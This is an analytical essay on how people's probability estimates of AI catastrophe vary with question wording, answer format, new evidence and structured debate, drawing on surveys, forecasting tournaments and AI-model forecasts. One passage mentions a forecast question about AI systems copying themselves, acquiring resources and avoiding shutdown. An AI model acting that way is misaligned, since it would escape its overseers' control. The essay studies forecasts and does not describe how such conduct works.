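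The Dutch study mixed the effect of a new occasion with that of a new answer scale. Research on guessing has kept the question fixed. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had 428 people guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Half of them had to guess again at once, without warning, and the other half three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and averaging cut the squared error by about 6.5% for the immediate second guess and about 16% for the one three weeks later.

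Averaging two guesses from the same person wouldn't reduce the error if people looked up a stored number. Suppose a guess misses the truth by b + e, where b is the error a person repeats every time (from a mistaken belief about airports, say) and e is noise that varies between occasions and averages zero. The expected squared error of one guess is b² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the average of two guesses it is b² + σ²/2, because independent noise partly cancels and the repeated error does not. Averaging therefore removes half the noise variance, so a 16% gain implies that noise makes up roughly a third of the squared error, and a 6.5% gain implies about an eighth. These figures are rough because the formula assumes two equally good guesses, and the second guesses were a bit worse.

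The results at the two delays probably differ because, after three weeks, people have forgotten their first answer and work out a new one from whatever comes to mind.

A year later, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to get the benefit of averaging a person's two estimates without the wait between them. They had students estimate the dates of historical events. Some students then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved these students' accuracy by about 4%, compared with almost nothing for students who simply guessed again. The students had knowledge that their first answers left out, and they needed prompting to use it. This fits Zaller and Feldman's explanation of unstable political opinions, which is that people answer from the considerations on top of their minds.

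Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be compared against a true value, so nobody can show that averaging a person's answers makes them more accurate. Averaging still gives a better measure of what the person typically thinks, but the scale also matters here. If Ann says 1% one month and 10% the next, the plain average is 5.5%, while the average on log-odds corresponds to about 3.2%. Her higher answer dominates the plain average, and this matters more when the figures are lower.

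### Three wordings of the extinction question

A person may give different figures for two questions without any noise in their estimates, because the questions may have different correct answers. The test is whether one consistent set of beliefs could produce both figures. AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers allows such a comparison because it included three versions of the extinction question. Each respondent saw only one version, along with the general question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

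| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes that add up to 100%, if human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

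In the second row, the group asked about extinction from losing control of AI systems gave a higher mean and twice the median of the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The narrower event can't be more likely, because the broader one includes it along with other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to build weapons. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey showed the same order, with means of 15.7% for the broader question and 20.5% for the narrower one. The most likely explanation is that naming a concrete route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine.

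The general question supports the same conclusion. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist, which should if anything raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment. Yet this question had the lowest mean answer. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them not extremely bad, and that seems to have lowered the high answers.

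The third row is 1.8 points below the first. Some drop is expected, because adding a deadline can only rule outcomes out, but this one is small enough that it could be due to chance. Researchers therefore either expected most of the risk to fall within the century or paid little attention to the deadline.

These effects are real but modest. The 3.2-point gap is about an eighth of the standard deviation between respondents, so you can predict very little about a researcher's answer from the version they saw. Rounding probably exaggerates the doubling of the median. If most people answer 1, 5, 10 or 20%, the median will usually be one of those numbers, and a few people's answers can move it from 5% to 10%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for groups. Individuals might still have answered inconsistently, because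 some could have gone up under another wording while others went down, and the medians would not show it.

### Percentages, odds and lightning strikes

Respondents answered all of those questions with a percentage. Changing the answer format had a far larger effect in an experiment that the economist Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. As part of the 2022 tournament, the institute asked several hundred members of the public the same forecasting questions as the experts. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

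The institute then asked the same people again, using a form that listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

That is a drop by a factor of 600,000, or 5.8 on the base-10 log-odds scale. The gap between the median superforecaster and the median AI expert, which the tournament's organisers spent months trying to narrow, is 0.9 on that scale. The new median put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at a third of the probability that a given baby will grow up to be president. It is hard to believe that the same people held both this view and the 2% view at once, and no change in AI in the meantime could explain the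 drop.

The cause is less clear, because the second form changed both the format and the list of examples. The institute later tried a list without its rarest events, and several people then chose the lowest probability still on it. That suggests the examples accounted for much of the difference. Karger sees two ways to read these answers. People may have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, or they may mean "very unlikely" and pick whatever number seems to fit that on the scale in front of them. In the second case, their belief is steady and only the number they give for it changes. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and then put its probability at around 15%.

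A reference point can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000, closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. This is a single anecdote, and Karger said it was still unknown whether examples help on average. The institute was running a larger experiment on risks with known frequencies, where it can score the answers. AI extinction has no known frequency, so no one can say whether 2% or 1 in 30 million was the distorted estimate.

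The 80,000 Hours interview also discussed trying both forms on superforecasters and AI experts as a next step. The institute hadn't done so then, and no result seems to have appeared since. Grace and colleagues suspect that researchers' answers would change less than the public's because researchers are used to numbers, which is plausible but a guess. They also note that those who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher figures. Many superforecasters and experts have stated a percentage before, and an expert who converts a remembered 10% into "1 in 10" will seem unaffected by the format without having reconsidered the risk.

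The AI Impacts survey shows that question format affects AI researchers' answers on a related subject, when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents received years and supplied probabilities, and the other half received probabilities and supplied years. The first group put a 50% chance on this happening within 34 years, and the second within 17. Respondents also dated the automation of all occupations almost 70 years later than the automation of all tasks (2116 against 2047), though the two sound like nearly the same event. These differences carry over to any catastrophe estimate based on when powerful AI will arrive.

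### Differences that a consistent person should show

Other differences between estimates are justified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of its expert panel, LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

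| AI catastrophe by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The largest of these six figures is 125 times the smallest, but one expert could hold all six without contradiction. Later dates leave more time for things to go wrong, and faster progress leaves governments and companies less time to adapt, which was the reason both optimists and pessimists gave in their written comments. A longer horizon alone can make a sceptic's estimate alarming. In a later project by the institute, people it had classed as sceptics about AI risk gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years.

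Estimates are also higher when the threshold for disaster is lower. The median expert in the same wave gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Conditional estimates also explain how a person's overall estimate can change for good reason while their view of the danger in each scenario stays the same. Suppose Carla agrees with the median expert on both scenarios for 2100 and, for simplicity, thinks that one or the other must come true. If she gives the rapid scenario a probability of 25%, her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. After a year of impressive AI models, she raises that probability to 50%, and her overall estimate rises to 6%, though she thinks rapid progress would be just as dangerous as before. A panel survey would record a 50% increase if it asked only for her overall estimate, and no change if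 it asked only for her two conditional estimates.

Carla's 25% can't be taken from an earlier LEAP wave that asked about similar scenarios, in which the average expert gave the rapid one 23%, because the experts were answering a different question. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noted, they were forecasting what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that the world would end up between two scenarios, and that the panel would split over which was closer, could answer 23% while giving no chance to a clear case of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report after critics objected to the figure being presented as a plain probability.

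### The same people under several wordings

There is little evidence on how one person's estimate of AI catastrophe varies with the wording of the question. The clearest case is the public follow-up to the 2022 tournament, in which the same people answered on both forms, but the institute has released only the medians and a remark that several people chose the lowest number on offer. AI Impacts has answers from more than 2,000 researchers to both the general question and an extinction question. Grace and colleagues compare these as group medians and as shares of respondents above 10%. Pairing each person's answers would show whether the researchers who gave high answers to one question also gave high answers to the other.

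In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. This ratio is useful for studying stability because it partly cancels out a respondent's tendency to give high probabilities for everything, whether from gloom or from rounding up.

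None of these designs put the same wording to anyone twice, so they can't separate the effect of wording from the variation in a person's answers from one occasion to the next. For example, one person's answers to equivalent wordings, such as a percentage and "1 in X" with no examples attached, might typically differ by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. If answers to identical wording a month apart typically differ by 0.3, the wording itself accounts for only √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4, because independent sources of variation add in squares. The 0.3 would also be a first measurement of occasion noise in catastrophe estimates.

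## How much a well-reasoned estimate should change

Carla put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4% because she gave rapid AI progress a 25% chance, with a 10% risk if it happens and a 2% risk if it doesn't. If by 2030 she learns whether rapid progress happened, and nothing else, her estimate will become either 10% or 2%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chances she gives them today, is her current 4%.

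If a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. If Carla expected to be at 6% on average after the news, she would already have reason to say 6% now. Writers on LessWrong call this rule conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

People can follow the rule and still know which way their estimate will probably go. Carla can be 75% sure that hers will fall by 2 points, with a 25% chance that it will rise by 6. Her expected change is zero because 0.75 × 2 equals 0.25 × 6.

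### Worry that a person can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people, himself included, often break this rule when they think about AI (*Predictable updating about AI risk*, 2023). When a company releases a stronger model, many people who try it become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but not if they had expected one about that good. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, but still felt a jolt when he first used one of the new ones. He thinks this happens because people can predict progress intellectually, but their gut feeling doesn't change until the technology is in front of them.

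One of his examples quantifies the mistake. Someone is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart". Before it arrives, they put the probability of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When the model turns out to be as smart as expected, their gut reacts and they jump to 50%. If they trust that reaction and could have foreseen it, their estimate should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% from the start.

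Such a person would also accept bad bets. Before the release, they might agree that, if the model is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, so the deal looks good. When the time comes, they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a ticket.)

The 42% depends on whether the later reaction deserves trust. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith says that deciding when to trust a later reaction is a matter of judgement. On AI he mostly sides with his future self, because that self will have seen more. Someone who thinks AI triggers fear the way planes do should side with the calmer, earlier self, because a later rise in their estimate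 would reflect fear rather than anything they had learned.

Some people should expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits an example to Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. Most likely there will be no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI within decades and thinks it carries a small risk should likewise grow a little more worried each year that AI progress doesn't stall. But the rise in the boat is small, so someone who sees no sign and jumps from 8% to 50% has either learned something else or never believed the 8%.

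The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. Someone whose estimate is 1% can expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x, because a higher chance would pull the average future estimate above today's. The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can expect at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%.

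### The formula for total movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a limit on how much an estimate should move in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

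E[Σ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p_T(1 − p_T)]

Here p₀ is the starting probability, p_T is the final one, and E is the average over all the ways the evidence could turn out. The proof uses simple algebra. For a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (1 − 2p)(q − p). Since q equals p on average, this difference is zero on average.

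Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the formula with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

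Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so expected movement can't exceed p₀(1 − p₀), however often the person revises. The table compares this limit with four possible histories.

| Start | Ceiling on expected movement | What the estimate does | Movement | Highest possible chance of this for a consistent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | Twelve monthly swings between 10% and 20% | 0.12 | 0.8% |
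| 10% | 0.09 | One jump to 45% | 0.12 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.09 | Twelve equal steps up to 20% | 0.0008 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | One jump to 5% | 0.0024 | 2% |

The last column uses the 1/x limit. For the swings, a rise from 10% to 20% has a chance of at most 1/2. A fall back to 10% raises the probability of no catastrophe from 80% to 90%, so its chance is at most 8/9. The chance of six rises and six falls is therefore at most (1/2 × 8/9)⁶, or about 0.8%. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the same argument in a comment about swings between 20% and 30%.

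Three of the four histories exceed the ceiling, but that doesn't make them irrational, because the ceiling applies to an average. If ten people say 10% and are right about the odds, one of them should end up at 100%, with a movement of at least 0.81 if the change comes in one jump. The other nine can end up near zero with hardly any movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single history starting at 10% must show a movement above 1.64 before a researcher can reject consistent updating with 95% confidence. Reaching that would take about 164 of the monthly swings, or nearly 14 years. The twelve swings look suspicious because they alternate regularly between up and down, a pattern the total doesn't capture.

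### Applying the formula to real people

Averaging over many people adds less power to the test than it would if their estimates changed independently, because everyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe follows the same news. If 200 panel members jump from 10% to 45% in the week of a shocking discovery, their changes are closer to one independent observation than to 200.

Augenblick and Rabin used data that largely avoid this problem, from 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in the answers could explain this only if its standard deviation were 13 points for a belief of 50%, which is implausibly large. The excess movement was also partly a stable characteristic of the person. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of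 a year tended to do the same in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who forecast more than average.

Estimates can move too much for several reasons. One is that people forget part of what they already knew. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, simulated people who gave their earlier belief 95% of its proper weight moved 14% too much, and those who gave it 75% moved 144% too much. Another is that people overreact to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this error, along with underreaction to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about extinction, so if this result carries over, headlines should move catastrophe estimates too much.

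Noise in the answers also adds movement. If each answer contains a random error with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² on average. If a person always believes 10% but their monthly answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, the answers will show an average movement of 0.005 a month and reach the lifetime ceiling of 0.09 after about a year and a half. Augenblick and Rabin found that modest noise did little harm in their simulations, but the beliefs they simulated moved from 50% to certainty. Catastrophe estimates stay unresolved for decades, so real movement is likely to be small and noise can easily exceed it.

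Rounding alone can produce the twelve swings if someone's belief varies slightly around 15% and they round to the nearest 10%. A researcher who concluded from these inconsistent answers that the person keeps changing their mind would be wrong.

### Why a steady figure can be right

The formula also implies that a good estimate may need to move very little. Someone who gives catastrophe by the end of 2100 a 10% chance has an expected movement of 0.09 over almost 900 months. If that movement is spread evenly, the typical monthly change is about one percentage point, so someone who answers in round numbers would often repeat the same figure for months.

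The right amount of movement can be smaller still. Suppose AI catastrophe would come without warning and is equally likely in every year. Each quiet year should then lower the 10% estimate by only about 0.13 points. If no catastrophe happened, the total movement up to 2100 would be about 0.0001. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of movement in a single history is too small for a consistent person. A critic who calls someone stubborn for keeping a steady figure therefore has to name the evidence that should have changed it and explain why the person should not already have expected that evidence.

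A large change can be right too, even for someone whose earlier figure made it very unlikely. The formula assumes that the person has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, and nobody has. People hear new arguments and find mistakes in their old ones. Carlsmith, who more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, thinks it better to say "oops" than to stay near a bad number for the sake of consistency. He also warns against reading too much into tiny probabilities. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The figure rises ten-billion-fold without any evidence because the first one was never a considered belief. The same could be true of someone who said 0.1% offhand and says 5% after a month of reading.

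### AI models that forecast every week

The formula is easiest to apply to forecasters who answer the same question often and don't remember their last answer. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. Each model does its own web research before answering each week. The dashboard shows the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

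In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast for 10 September of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The ceilings on expected movement are therefore 0.0047, 0.056 and 0.108. These forecasts are from a single day, and the test needs a series of weekly ones.

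Even with a long run, noise would be a problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts extinction question five times each on one day. The reliability was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. The averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across models, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 points among one model's repeated answers. If one such model answered every week, noise alone would add 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 a week to the sum of squared changes, reaching the lifetime ceiling for a 10% estimate in just over half a year. The noise in AIRO's estimate is probably smaller, because it takes the median of four models. The institute could measure it by running each model several times on the same day.

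Changes in the line-up are harder to correct for. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with one model per family. When a new model replaces an old one, the median can therefore change even if no model's forecast has. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so a replacement could change the median a lot. A fair test would follow each model separately for as long as it stays on the dashboard.

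AIRO can also be used to test for the mistake that Carlsmith describes. The models forecast that the top score on the index would be 176 on 10 March 2027. Each model also forecast the risk of catastrophe if the score reached the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, and this condition raised the median risk for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score does come in that high and little else changes, the same models should then forecast about 0.67%. If they give a much higher figure, and do so again in later rounds, their advance forecasts were too low, as Carlsmith's were.

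## What happened to estimates over months of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put people who disagreed strongly about AI into months of organised debate and recorded their catastrophe estimates before and after. Both times the estimates moved a little, and most of the gap between the two sides remained.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them counted as AI experts. Ezra Karger described the tournament's four stages to 80,000 Hours. In the first, participants made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, they revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third, the organizers merged these into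 mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

The institute paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. It couldn't pay for accuracy on events in 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. This rewarded people for understanding the other side, but the score didn't depend on their own estimate, so nobody lost money by leaving it unchanged.

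The AI extinction question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First median | Final median | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −0.31 |

The final median estimates for AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Some accounts of the tournament, and Karger at one point in the interview, give 1% and 6% as the final figures for AI extinction, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

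The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, which looks like convergence, but in log-odds it fell only from 1.10 to 0.91. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and 8 times at the end. The superforecasters' median also went down after they had spent months reading arguments for a higher risk, which is evidence against the idea that the two sides persuaded each other.

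Karger doesn't put much weight on the drop in the experts' estimates either. The drop is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, but the experts had debated in teams and read the same news. Karger thinks they might have become less worried because more people were paying attention to AI safety that year, which would have happened without the tournament.

### Who stayed until the end

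A group's median can also change because some members leave. According to tournament report figures quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

A group's median can change when its membership changes, even if nobody revises a forecast, and Hadshar's summary contains an example. It reports the tournament forecasts of only those participants who answered a later survey from the institute. Of the 88 superforecasters who had given a forecast for AI extinction, 78 answered the survey, and their median tournament forecast was 0.225%, against 0.38% for all 88. Of the 29 AI experts, 21 answered, and their median was 2%, against 3% for all 29. Leaving out ten superforecasters moved the group's median by 0.23 in log-odds, about twice as far as four months of debate had.

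The experts' fall from 6% to 3% could partly reflect who was still answering. Comparing first and last figures for only the people who gave both would rule this out. The institute announced that few individuals changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

### The survey afterwards

The further survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, without teams or payment for accuracy. It repeated one tournament question word for word, which asked whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Hadshar treats growth that fast as a sign of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

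| Chance of growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | Tournament median | Later survey median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' estimate looks steady, while the AI experts' estimate seems to have fallen by four fifths. That fall may only mean that the five AI experts who answered this question in the tournament were a poor sample, since at least 18 of the 23 in the later survey hadn't answered it then. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was under way, which if anything should have raised the estimate.

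The survey changed the extinction question, asking participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%, which Hadshar reads as more than four times their earlier 0.225%. Some or all of the rise could come from the wording, because the later question didn't mention AI as the cause, and the median superforecaster in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

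### Why so few people moved

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, called the lack of agreement the tournament's most puzzling scientific result, because rational people with money at stake had exchanged millions of words and hardly converged.

Several participants thought the debate had been less substantial than its word count suggests. One, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and no longer remembering the reasoning well by the time it came. This participant's teammates were about a dozen usernames, mostly anonymous. Another participant wanted video calls and doubted that such complicated topics could be discussed well in comment threads. Karger remembers exchanges that made no progress, such as an expert citing the philosopher Toby Ord's risk figures and a superforecaster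 replying that this was one philosopher's opinion. In other exchanges, someone would point out a fact that another person had overlooked, and that person would update their forecast.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less charitable explanation that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run, which would make their own forecasts seem less unusual to them than they were.

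The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one. Someone who expects AI to improve about as fast as everyone else expects, and who thinks the danger begins when it passes human ability, would give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so whatever kept the estimates apart wasn't wholly specific to AI. But the pessimism didn't extend to every risk. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, where the historical record gives some guide.

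### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute ran a second debate in April and May 2023, with 22 people, to find out whether better engagement would help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had written good explanations. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

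Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view before the two looked for events that might change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

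| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so whether they became more worried depends on which average is used. One sceptic raised an estimate at least a thousandfold, from 0.0000001%, but this may have been the one participant whose estimate rose only because the first figure contained a typing error. A thousandfold change at that level makes no visible difference to the group's mean.

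All of the sceptics had said less than 1% in the tournament, but in April 2023 one of them gave an opening estimate of 3%, the highest in the group. The question now included collapse as well as extinction, but few people would expect that to triple the answer. This person may have changed their mind in the months since the tournament, or the difference may have been occasion noise.

More people changed their estimates during the eight weeks than one would guess from the medians. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting the one with the typing error.

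Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and most of them didn't credit the debate. Three pointed to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4. One of these went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public awareness that made a slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and the third from 21% to 18% because regulation in the European Union and the United States now looked likely. A fourth had gained a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, so their catastrophe estimate fell although their worry about AI may not have. The sixth gave no reason.

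Only the fourth person's reason closely resembles an argument they might have met in the project. A panel survey would have recorded six falls of different sizes, and researchers could easily have attributed them to the debate because they happened during it. Asking people for their reasons helps to tell the causes apart, although people aren't always right about why they changed their minds.

### What the sceptics and the worried agreed on

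Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their lists for the opposing side mostly matched the ones that side wrote for itself. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list for the concerned group left out that group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

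Participants also forecast that future events would change their estimates only a little. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimates from 0.1% to about 1%. They had therefore predicted that their estimates would hold steady, and a consistent person at 0.1% has to expect little movement anyway.

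Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. That is reasonable, because people whose judgement you trust may have noticed something you missed. But if each member waits for the others to change their minds, the whole group could keep its view for longer than the evidence warrants.

The two groups' estimates were close when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These outcomes were extinction through AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people didn't intend), and average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10 because of AI. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

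The sceptics' median answer to the wider question was 2.55 higher in log-odds than their final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, which eight weeks of debate had moved by 0.08. The two answers are consistent, since the wider question covered a longer period and more kinds of disaster and should produce a higher figure. The sceptics also expected events to take much longer than the concerned group did. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

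The list of outcomes may have raised the sceptics' total too. AI researchers gave higher figures when the AI Impacts question included a specific route to disaster, and this question listed several. Even if the true agreement was weaker, sceptics and concerned participants agreed about where AI is heading far more than their estimates of 0.12% and 20% suggest. Part of the gap remains when only the severity changes. When the outcome was the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the median was 1% for sceptics and 32% for concerned participants.

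### Why a gap between groups makes people look steady

The test-retest correlation for all 22 participants together would probably be high, but it would be weak evidence of whether individuals keep their positions relative to one another. The example below, with six invented people, shows why.

| Person | Group | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptic | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 2 | Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.1% |
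| 3 | Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 4 | Concerned | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | Concerned | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | Concerned | 40% | 10% |

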